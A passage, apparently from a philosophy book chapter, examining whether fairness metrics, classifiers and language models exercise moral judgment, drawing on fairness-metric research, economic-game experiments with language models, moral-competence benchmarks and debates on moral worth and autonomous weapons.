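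*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) raises the same kind of problem for metrics that compare individuals, which require a system to treat similar people similarly. Somebody has to define "similar", and a definition that draws on past privilege can reproduce it. If a bank counts two applicants as similar only when their families have owned property for the same length of time, it can treat every similar pair alike and still favour people whose grandparents were allowed to buy houses.

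*I think this is fair* (2025) reports that experts have proposed 109 fairness metrics, most of which measure outcomes. It is much harder to measure whether people understand a decision and feel respected. The experts must choose which groups to compare, which metrics to use and how large a gap to tolerate. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company that tells a judge it has mathematically proven its algorithm fair. The proof may be correct for one definition of fairness, but the algorithm may violate others that the judge would consider more important.

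Asking the public would not settle the matter either. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of all political leanings liked an algorithm that treated everyone equally regardless of group and disliked one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the equal one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. For bail, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed about it. These disagreements arose partly because people had different views about who, if anyone, was marginalised.

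A classifier trained to satisfy equal error rates cannot take part in the argument over which fairness metric to use. An engineer could write a second program to select a metric, perhaps by estimating how much harm each kind of error does, but somebody would have to decide which harms it counts and how heavily. This doesn't rule out a machine that could weigh such considerations for itself, but it would have to be a very different kind of machine, able to represent what a borrower or a defendant is owed and change its metric in response to reasons.

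### Discriminating with accurate scores

People who have no interest in fairness can also satisfy a fairness metric. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. It knows every applicant's income and credit history but bases its scores on postal district alone.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 25 per cent. In one district it has 1,000 black applicants, of whom 600 have a 10 per cent risk and 400 have a 60 per cent risk. Their average risk is 30 per cent, so the bank gives them all that score and refuses them all, including the 600 safe borrowers. If white applicants from that district also default at 30 per cent, the scores are perfectly calibrated. Most white applicants live in safer districts and get their loans. The bank's prejudice costs it the profit it could have made from the 600. This resembles redlining, the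 illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

An inexperienced engineer who forgot to include income and credit history could produce exactly the same scores. Checking calibration would not show whether the scores came from her mistake or the bank's plan. Comparing error rates might show the harm in this case, but not which of the two caused it.

The difficulty goes beyond this example. Hardt and colleagues call a metric "oblivious" if it depends only on people's groups, their scores or decisions, and what they actually did. They construct two situations in which the pattern of groups, scores and repayments is identical, so any oblivious metric must give the same result for both. In the first, the best available score uses group membership directly, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, the best score depends only on wealth, which differs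 between the groups and itself affects repayment. Many people would call the first profiling and be less troubled by the second.

Oblivious metrics therefore measure behavioural similarity. If a classifier and a scrupulous loan officer make the same decisions about the same people, they get the same scores, however they reach those decisions. Determining whether the two are also functionally equivalent would require examining what information the classifier uses and why.

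### Fairness as equal concern

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for the plight of people in different groups, not on the outcomes those groups receive. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent ill treatment because they demand goodwill from one another, and on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the labour market. On their theory, a decision-maker's decision thresholds come from her preferences, including how much she minds each kind of error. If she cares about one group less than another, the difference will show in the thresholds she applies to them.

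A simplified version of a calculation by Corbett-Davies and Goel shows how attitudes to error produce a threshold. Let r be an applicant's probability of default, D the cost of lending to someone who defaults, and W the cost of wrongly refusing someone who would repay. Lending has an expected cost of r × D, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − r) × W. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

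r > W ÷ (W + D)

A lender who thinks a default is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal sets W at 1 and D at 3, and refuses people whose risk is above 25 per cent. Suppose she minds a wrongful refusal only half as much when it happens to someone from group B. For that group, W is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 14 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, a member of group A gets a loan and a member of group B does not. The applicant from group B has reason to resent this, because the lender gave her disappointment half as much weight as a group A applicant's.

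One can infer a decision-maker's concern for different groups from its thresholds, but only with care. The redlining bank's single threshold of 25 per cent suggests equal concern, and its unequal concern appears only when one compares its decisions with the risks it could have calculated from the information it had. Unequal thresholds can also suggest unequal concern where there is none. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the possibility that detention does more damage in black communities than in white ones. If so, a judge who cared equally about everybody would have a reason to require a higher risk before detaining a black defendant.

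When a machine applies a threshold, it is less clear whose concern the threshold expresses. If a bank's managers chose W and D, it is presumably theirs. But nobody may have chosen those values. A classifier trained to imitate past loan officers can learn a lower threshold for group B from their decisions, even if those officers have all retired and the present managers would object strongly. In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the algorithm finds the costs that will close the gap between groups. The constraint determines those costs, so nobody need believe that a wrongful refusal is really worse for one group than for another. The managers' concern, if they have any, shows in their decision to impose the constraint.

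One might also attribute the concern to the machine. The costs affect its decisions in roughly the way that a loan officer's attitudes to error affect hers, and a functionalist could take that as a start. But her attitudes have other connections. If the law changed so that people refused a loan also lost their homes, a lender who cared about applicants would begin to mind wrongful refusals much more, and her threshold would rise. The classifier's threshold would stay where it was until somebody changed it. It contains a number where the lender has an estimate of how badly off a refusal would leave someone, so it is hard to see how the number could amount to concern for anyone's plight. (How much responsibility the designers bear is a further question.)

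### Fairness without a motive

On a rival view, fairness is a property of outcomes or procedures and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A coin toss is a fair way to decide which team kicks off, even though a coin cannot care about either team. Two selfish children can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses first. The cutter makes the pieces equal because she expects the other child to take any larger piece.

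American law contains both ideas, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids government agents to act with a discriminatory purpose. In housing and employment, however, a practice can be illegal because of its effects. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled against the company, regardless of its motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the policy would have been legal despite having the same effect on black employees.

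Defenders of the motive-free view can point out that this is often what people most want to know. An applicant who would have repaid needs the loan whether the bank refused her out of malice or because a spreadsheet was missing a column. Supporters of the concern theory can reply that malice wrongs her in a further way, and that carelessness on this scale may itself show how little the bank cares.

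The two views disagree about some cases. For example, a bigoted bank manager might order a scoring system meant to exclude group B, but the contractor misreads the instructions and delivers an accurate one. The bank then lends to everyone on the same terms. If fairness depends on outcomes or procedures, the lending is fair and the manager merely failed to discriminate. If it depends on concern, group B still has a complaint against him, even though none of its members has lost a loan.

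One doesn't need to choose between the motive-free view and the concern theory to assess machine morality, because on either view a system called fair need not be a fair-minded agent. If the motive-free view is right, a classifier can be fair in the same sense as a coin toss, which implies nothing about its character. If the concern theory is right, a classifier without concern is at most an instrument of somebody else's fairness or unfairness. It would be a mistake to call a classifier fair in the motive-free sense and then praise it as one would a fair-minded person.

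### The classifier's reasons

A fairness constraint often makes a classifier less accurate, but this is not a net sacrifice if the objective function includes the penalty for unfairness. The more equal classifier then has the better total, just as the queen sacrifice left the chess program with a better expected score. The bank may lose money, but in Reich and Vijaykumar's lending example, their method produced more profit than leaving out sensitive information, and creditworthy people were also more likely to get loans.

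Loan applicants and defendants, unlike captured chess pieces or simulated apple gatherers, clearly have interests, and they have claims against the bank or the court.

Those claims may be why the engineers added the constraint, but they are not why the classifier makes its decisions. If an engineer instead told the training algorithm to equalise error rates between people convicted of fraud and everyone else, it would adjust the penalties for errors in the same way. Most people think that ethnic groups have a much stronger claim to equal treatment by a lender than convicted fraudsters do. The algorithm can't take this difference into account, because it receives only a label for each group.

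The classifier does not judge that equal error rates are right, either. A clerk who applies the bank's thresholds may be no more able to change them than the classifier is. But she can notice that she keeps turning away people who would obviously repay, wonder whether the thresholds are fair, and complain to her manager or refuse to keep applying them.

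## Language models that share, punish unfairness and give moral reasons

Unlike the bank's classifier, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss which fairness metric to use. If someone asks it whether a bank should equalise its error rates, it will answer in moral terms and give reasons. If she then describes an applicant whom the answer overlooks, the model will often withdraw part of the answer and offer different reasons. People do all this when they make moral judgments, but the model learned from the vast number of moral arguments that people have written down. A system that only imitated judgment could therefore produce much the same text as one that judged, so experimenters have to look for situations in which the two would behave differently.

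### Where the moral language comes from

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train the network on a huge collection of human writing, adjusting it to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. People usually follow "she cut the cake in half because that was only" with "fair", so training makes "fair" more likely there. The collection also contains advice columns, apologies, philosophy papers and reports of economic experiments.

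Developers then train the model on people's preferences between answers. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Raters should prefer an answer that scores two points more than another about 88 per cent of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. If raters like answers that divide money evenly and explain why, the model will produce more of them. *Reasoning models* get further training in writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps become part of the text the model continues, so a consideration it writes down can change its final answer.

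Companies also write principles for ranking answers. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, describes how moral disagreements become a portable principle, label, score or ordered list. Much of the moral judgment therefore takes place when the company chooses the principles and thresholds, before the model answers anything. This makes moral words from a model weaker evidence of moral judgment than the same words from someone who had never read any. It does not prove that the model only imitates, since a child also learns moral words from adults who praise some answers and correct others.

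### Games about giving and punishing

Economists study generosity and fairness with simple games, and researchers now describe the same games to language models. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, in which case both get nothing. In the third-party punishment game, an observer watches one player divide money with another and can pay to reduce the divider's earnings.

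*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses pooled results from human players. In the dictator game, dictators give away 28 per cent of their money on average. In the ultimatum game, proposers offer 40 per cent, and responders reject 16 per cent of offers. Purely selfish players would give nothing as dictators, accept any positive offer and never pay to punish on a stranger's behalf.

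*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model it is a decision maker, asks it to divide $100 with another player and has it reply with only a whole number. Two other versions of the prompt change one word, to describe the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model divides an amount between $5 and $15, sometimes after the researchers have induced a state they call sadness. In that state, reasoning models gave more than in a neutral condition, as people do, while other models shifted less consistently. Nothing about the recipient had changed, so something besides the recipient's need or claim was affecting the gift. The same is true of sad people, so the result is a poor way to distinguish models from people.

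### Outrage on behalf of a stranger

The third-party game is a better test of moral concern, because the observer has suffered no loss. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults over 796,100 decisions. The agents all came from four models, with 1,017 from each. The reasoning models were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the models that answer directly were GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each agent was one of these models answering under a description of one human participant, which gave the person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires, including one on sensitivity to injustice.

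In each round, two players had jointly earned 30 points on a simple task, and the first proposed how to divide them. The proposals ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in his favour. The observer had 10 points and learned what punishing the first player would cost, from 0 to 9 points. Punishment reduced the first player's earnings to zero and did nothing for the second player. Combining the six divisions with the ten costs gave 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players. A point was worth a hundredth of a yuan to the human observers and nothing to the models, so even the most expensive punishment cost the humans less than a tenth of a yuan.

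Observers reported their emotions after seeing the division and again after deciding. They gave one number for how negative or positive the emotion was, from −100 to 100, and another for its intensity. Liu and colleagues asked for numbers partly to make it harder for the models to rely on memorised phrases.

The models reported more negative emotions about unfair divisions than people did, by 19 to 48 points on average. They also punished more. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds. If people punished 30 per cent of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish about 83 per cent of the time. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed roughly level, and generally depended much less on cost.

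Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each group's decisions from the unfairness, the cost of punishing and the reported emotions, and estimated how much each input contributed. A negative figure for cost means that higher costs discouraged punishment.

| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of emotion | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
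| Influence of cost | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Overall distance from the human pattern | 19.0 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 | |

The reasoning models came closest to people overall and took more account of cost than the other two models. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. Liu and colleagues compare this pattern to child development, in which children first react strictly and emotionally to unfairness, then gradually come to balance fairness against cost. Four models are too few to establish a trajectory, and one of the non-reasoning models, the tested version of DeepSeek-V3, came out after the reasoning model o3-mini. On emotion alone, the reasoning models were further from people than GPT-3.5.

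A strict threshold is compatible with moral judgment, since someone could sincerely believe that any unequal division of jointly earned money is wrong. But that person would probably still think 20:10 worse than 16:14, and might hesitate to take all 16 points from a player who had kept one point too many. The models' insensitivity to the size of the wrong fits the researchers' suggestion that the models were applying a learned rule, "punish unfairness", with little adjustment to the case. Their insensitivity to cost is harder to interpret, because they had nothing to lose.

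### Whether the reported emotion did anything

Emotion and punishment could occur together simply because unfair divisions cause both. To test whether emotion affected the decisions, Liu and colleagues removed only the emotion reports from some games. Both people and models punished more when they had to report an emotion. The effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same size in o3-mini. Some people instead solved a sum and clicked the answer on an identical grid. This did not make them punish more, so in people the increase came from reporting an emotion, not from the extra task.

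Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state instead of a fixed rule. Their experiment does show that asking for an emotion changes what the models do, but a simpler explanation is that each model is continuing a text that now includes its reported emotion, such as "−80". In human writing, people who say they are furious about an injustice often go on to punish it, so a model trained on such writing would become more likely to punish even if it had no emotion-like state before the question.

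An experimenter could compare these explanations by secretly changing the number after the model had written it. If changing −80 to 80 made the model accept the division, its decision would depend on the written number. If the model still punished, the cause would be how the network had processed the division itself. Researchers could then look inside the network for a state that unfairness triggers and that makes punishment more likely, as Liu and colleagues also recommend.

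Volkov's simulated agents grew angry only when a partner betrayed them, whereas these models responded to unfairness between strangers, which is closer to moral indignation. This difference matters to emotionists, who tie moral concepts to emotions. But a functional copy of indignation needs a state with the right causes and effects, and a number in a model's output has only some of them.

### Changing the payoffs

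A model that has read hundreds of reports of the ultimatum game may repeat what people usually do in it. Bin Tareaf therefore used a version in which copying people's usual choices can lose points. A responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants as many points as possible should reject offers below 40 and accept offers above it. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same series of offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points.

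The study covered twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, had its threshold where the new payoffs required. Two models' thresholds shifted part of the way, and two shifted in the wrong direction. Three models had no threshold in either game. Another had a threshold only in the altered game, at the level where people's thresholds fall in the ordinary game.

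These failures are weak evidence about larger and newer systems, but the same method could test those too. Even if a model passes by moving the threshold to 40, that shows only that it has understood the rules and can work out what serves the responder. Kant's shopkeeper, who deals honestly out of self-interest, could do the same. To test for fairness, an experimenter would need to change what somebody is owed.

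Bin Tareaf also changed how the games were presented. Swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points, but this was unusual. Presenting the same information differently affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing what the models were told affected it in 56 of 111. So the models mostly responded to content, though this ranged from the size of the group to labels that described one action as acting fairly and the other as exploiting.

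### Performance and competence

In 2026 Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, several at Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of May's university, the roadmap rests on a distinction between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A hospital that wanted help with allocating organ transplants would need a model with moral competence, because one that had only performed well on familiar cases might fail on an unfamiliar one.

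Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. We usually explain people's good performance by their competence. That inference is less secure for a language model, which may have seen the question and several good answers to it during training. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Well-written answers do not show that a model has such commitments. In a modified moral Turing test, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* found that the machine's answers were higher in quality.

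The roadmap's remedy is to write new questions that a model cannot have seen, including some where the obvious answer is wrong. The same scenario should also appear in different wordings and formats. May and his co-authors mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief open reply.

A second difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and many others only seem to. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party. A competent judge would take the party into account but ignore the day of the week, which makes the lie no better or worse. Philosophers call the capacity to recognise reasons as reasons, and to act differently when the reasons differ, *reasons-responsiveness*. A test of it must vary both relevant and irrelevant details, because a model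 that changed its verdict after every new detail would pass a test that varied only the relevant ones.

The third difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures, so evaluators need to decide whose standards a model should meet. May and his co-authors suggest that this could take a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues describe a related problem in the models themselves, which can argue from incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint. That makes it hard to say which of a model's answers, if any, expresses its own judgment. Human debaters can also argue for either side, but they have their own views outside the debate.

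Other researchers think existing tests make the task too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worry that these tests may not capture the moral reasoning that real decisions demand. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues point out that test scenarios often highlight the morally important facts, so a model doesn't have to notice for itself that, for example, a patient never agreed to an operation. They propose testing whether a model can identify the relevant features, weigh them, say what reasons they provide, reach a coherent judgment and recognise when it needs more information. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a similar list of abilities for moral understanding. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and that definition alone would include the shopkeeper. Their five abilities require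 more than he shows when he sets his prices, but they don't require any particular motive.

May doubts that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might have it. The roadmap therefore treats moral competence as something a machine could in principle have and a good test could detect.

### Values and the features that accompany them

Researchers can test which of two features a system responds to by presenting them together and then separating them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options thoroughly, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that had learned why she chose them would recommend a specialist who explains things well, whereas one that had learned the coincidence would recommend another family doctor.

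The benchmark turns this into an experiment. A model sees up to 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value always accompanies a superficial feature. The user might consistently prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. In the test, the pairs are swapped:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal (chosen) | Promotes justice, informal |
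| Test | Avoids harm, informal | Promotes justice, formal |

The model has to predict which option the user would choose. Its choice shows whether it followed the value (the first option) or the style (the second). The benchmark used eleven values, including keeping faith, repairing past wrongs and benevolence, in settings such as health care and finance.

Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, significantly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones on the whole, and seeing 40 examples was no more help than seeing five. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate, while telling them to look for the underlying value raised it a little:

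| | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| All nine models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and none had the later kind of training in reasoning, so newer systems may do better. The scores are also easy to misread, because the examples support both explanations equally well and a user might care more about formal language than about how an assistant weighs harm and justice. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value is not always the reasonable prediction. When they tested whether people could connect the values with the choices, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but those participants already knew which value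 the user preferred. The models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have had difficulty working out the value from the choices.

The benchmark tests whether a model can identify someone else's values. A good psychologist might do this for a client whose values she rejects, and a decent person might be bad at it. A high score would therefore show that a model can represent values and separate them from style, which moral judgment about people probably requires. It would not show that the model itself cares about harm or justice.

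### Adding a reason to a dilemma

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested models' own verdicts, starting with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for example by killing the leader of a gang that has taken hostages. They then added one of three kinds of detail. Some versions stated the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Others described suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams. The rest replaced strangers with the decision maker's family.

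Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with three forms of question, both orders of the two actions and ten repetitions of each combination. The researchers then calculated

shift = share of answers that break the rule with the detail − share without it

A model that broke the rule in 12 of 60 answers to the original and 18 of 60 answers to the new version would have shifted by 10 percentage points. Most average shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule. Models that initially favoured the rules strongly shifted about as much as the others. The shifts are evidence against one kind of imitation, because a model that recited the same verdict for a familiar type of dilemma would not have shifted. They are also unlikely to have come from the question format, because the results were averaged over question forms and orders.

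Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted most when family was involved, by 12 points, and least when the consequences were spelled out, by 8. Most models showed the reverse pattern, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that responded most to emotion and relationships. Models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to added details as people did. OpenHermes, a small model, matched people on only 35 per cent of the originals, but its responses to the added details were closer to theirs than those of several models that matched people more often.

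These shifts show reasons-responsiveness only if the changed details were reasons. Many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, so replacing strangers with family changes the moral situation, although a strict impartialist would disagree. When the researchers added the hostages' screams, they tried to keep the outcomes the same and change only how prominent they were. If a reader could already tell that the hostages were terrified, the screams add no new reason, and a model that changes its verdict because of them is responding to vividness. People do this too, and many regret it when they notice.

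Sauter and Schirmer point out that they did not test morally irrelevant changes for comparison. An extra sentence about the weather might also have made the models more willing to break the rule. Without that comparison, their results show that moral details affect the models' verdicts, but not that the models distinguish moral details from morally irrelevant ones.

They also looked inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, for dilemmas with and without an added detail, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They could then change the activity while the model was answering:

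new activity = old activity + α × direction

They rescaled the result to keep its overall size the same. Positive values of α made the model more sensitive to the added detail, and negative values reduced or reversed its effect, though scores on general tests fell by one to three percentage points. This is evidence about the model's inner organisation as well as its output, because something in the network that reflects the added detail helps to cause the verdict. It is a modest step towards functional equivalence, because a person's concern for hostages also affects what she notices, remembers and regrets, and the experiment examined only one choice between two actions.

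### Putting the four questions to a language model

The researchers gave the models no use for the money in these games, so a model that kept $50 instead of $100 gave up nothing it needed. A human observer who pays to punish loses real money, though very little. If a model's developers rewarded even-handed answers, its training also favoured an equal split. A stricter test of whether a model will make a sacrifice could give it a budget that it needs to complete a task.

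The other players in these games were imaginary, but when people ask language models about their debts, illnesses and quarrels, a real person's interests are at stake.

It is harder to tell whether that person's good or claim is the model's reason for acting. The evolved robots could not detect how much food another robot had, while the models in *Outraged AI* clearly responded to what the second player received. They might have been responding to a claim to equal treatment or simply to unequal numbers. Suppose the second player had done a third of the work and had agreed in advance to a third of the reward. A 20:10 split of the points would then be fair on many views, so a system responding to her claim should stop punishing, while one responding to unequal numbers would continue. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week, should make no difference to the first system. Even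 if a model passed such tests across many unfamiliar cases, they would show only that it tracks the considerations that matter, which a skilled adviser who wanted only her fee could also do. The tests also could not show whether the model experiences outrage, because its training taught it to write reports of feelings.

On the last question, language models differ from every earlier case. A model can write Sparks's question, "yes, but would it be right?", and since it continues from its own text, the answer it writes can change its decision. Whether this counts as asking depends on what produces the words. Freire and colleagues favour describing a model's dialogue as role-play, in which the model writes what a conscientious character would write without holding a view itself. Joyce would require the model to subscribe to a practical standard. One sign that it did would be that it kept to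 its judgment when a user pressed it with flattery or bad arguments, changed it in response to good arguments, and acted on it when a task required action.

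## Whether the machine acts for the right reasons

Suppose a language model stuck to fair divisions under pressure, listened to good arguments and coped with unfamiliar cases. A critic could still object that it did so only because its training had rewarded fair answers. Similar objections apply to all the machines described so far, and the argument behind them has five steps:

1. An act earns moral credit only if the agent does it for moral reasons.
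2. Only a being that acts for moral reasons makes moral judgments.
3. Machines do what they do because of an objective, a rule or a learned pattern.
4. Nothing that acts because of an objective, a rule or a learned pattern acts for moral reasons.
5. Therefore machines earn no moral credit and make no moral judgments.

Step 2 is too strong. A man who decides he ought to visit his sick father but goes to the pub instead has made a moral judgment without acting on it. Kant's shopkeeper could also judge that overcharging is wrong while setting his prices for profit. Moral judgment more plausibly requires the ability to act for moral reasons, though an externalist may doubt even that. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to giving machines moral credit than to saying that they make moral judgments.

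Step 1 has wide support, but philosophers disagree about which reasons earn credit, and the answer affects how much a machine would need.

### Moral worth and Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers use the term "moral worth" for the credit that an act earns. On a view associated with Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right. Barbara Herman supports this view with the example of a woman who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy moves her to help him, but he may well be a thief. It would have moved her in the same way if he had been a curator, so when sympathy leads to a right act, it is partly by luck. If she had wanted to do what was right, she would have had a reason to ask what he was carrying.

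A scene in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* suggests a different view. Huck, a white boy from the slave-owning South, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped slavery. Huck believes, as everyone around him does, that helping Jim is a kind of theft from Jim's owner, and he sets off to report him. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

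On the Kantian view, Huck earns no credit because he did not think his act was right. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks he deserves credit. As she reads the story, Huck's time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person, and it is wrong to hand Jim over because he is a person. Julia Markovits similarly argues in *Acting for the right reasons* (2010) that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Someone who holds this view can reply to Herman that the museum helper noticed the stranger's difficulty but missed the signs of a burglary, which were also morally relevant.

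The Kantian standard requires a machine to have a concept of rightness and to be moved by it. Arpaly's and Markovits's standard requires it only to respond to considerations such as someone's pain or claim. This is easier to meet but still excludes many machines. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into people. It avoids other objects in the same way, so the danger of hurting someone is not its reason. A self-driving car responds more selectively to people's safety, but not to injustice or to violations of their rights.

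Arpaly also takes Huck's act to show that credit does not depend on correct moral judgment, because he acted against his own mistaken judgment. If she is right, a machine might in principle deserve credit for an act without judging it right, so the critic needs separate arguments for the two halves of step 5.

### Explaining an act and acting on a reason

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which she does it. If a woman misses a lecture because she overslept, oversleeping explains her absence but wasn't her reason for staying away. If she sees her doctor because she keeps oversleeping, that is her reason for going. A robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour, and Sandis asks whether it can also act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

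Step 4 overlooks this distinction. A nurse gives a patient morphine because he is in pain. Her training or the state of her brain could also explain her act, but those explanations don't compete with the first, since her training is part of what makes her respond to his pain. So a critic who has traced a machine's behaviour to its programming still has to show that the machine doesn't treat anything as a reason for what it does, or that the considerations it responds to are not moral ones.

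Semler discusses the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that some learning systems act for reasons in a minimal sense. These systems learn which situations tend to follow from each action, then look several steps ahead and choose the action with the highest predicted total reward. The facts they have learned count in favour of some actions, given the systems' goals. A system could meet this standard without acting for moral reasons, for example when it chooses the branch that drops five coconuts over the one that drops three.

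Semler then asks whether ChatGPT might act for moral reasons when it refuses to write something sexist. She treats its training on human rankings as a method of the kind Butlin describes. This classification is doubtful, because the extra network in that training predicts how people would rate an answer, not what situation an action will lead to. But her conclusion doesn't depend on it. Semler argues that ChatGPT at best acts in accordance with moral reasons, because it responds to human preferences and would have written sexist answers if raters had preferred them. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

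This comparison may fit, but the evidence for it is incomplete. A boy brought up by bigots would also have turned out differently, and we don't conclude that a decent man merely wants his parents' approval. The raters are also usually absent when the finished model answers a question. Their preferences shaped the network, which may now respond to how raters would react, to the insult to women, or just to certain words. Semler takes it to be predicting approval, but a system that learned something by winning approval need not still be seeking it. (She also argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, which would mean that they don't act on considerations of any kind.)

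### Weapons that choose their targets

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply these ideas to autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. They wanted objections that better sensors or software could never remove. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out one of their arguments as follows:

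1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgment, moral judgment must be codifiable, meaning that one could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues spend most of their effort on the second step. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that any moral code, however carefully drawn up, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Suppose a weapon's code forbids it to fire on unarmed people. The weapon would then spare an unarmed man who is directing artillery fire by telephone. If its programmers add an exception for people who help the enemy by telephone, the weapon may kill a woman calling an ambulance for a wounded enemy soldier.

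Moral particularists go further than McDowell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that the most uncompromising of them think there are no defensible moral principles. More cautious particularists accept that there may be some, but deny that good moral thinking depends on them. Purves and colleagues also point to philosophers who accept moral principles but think that applying them takes sensitivity and imagination. Purves and colleagues leave open whether moral judgment requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts about particular cases until they fit together. They think no computer could have any of these, and they rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour.

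They admit they could be wrong about morality or computers, but say that if they are right, their conclusion will apply to all future AI.

#### Learned systems and the codifiability argument

The first step is plausible for a weapon whose programmers write out its rules. *Should we stop killer robots?* replies that a program can instead infer principles from sample cases, and that a computer simulation of a human brain might not need anyone to write principles.

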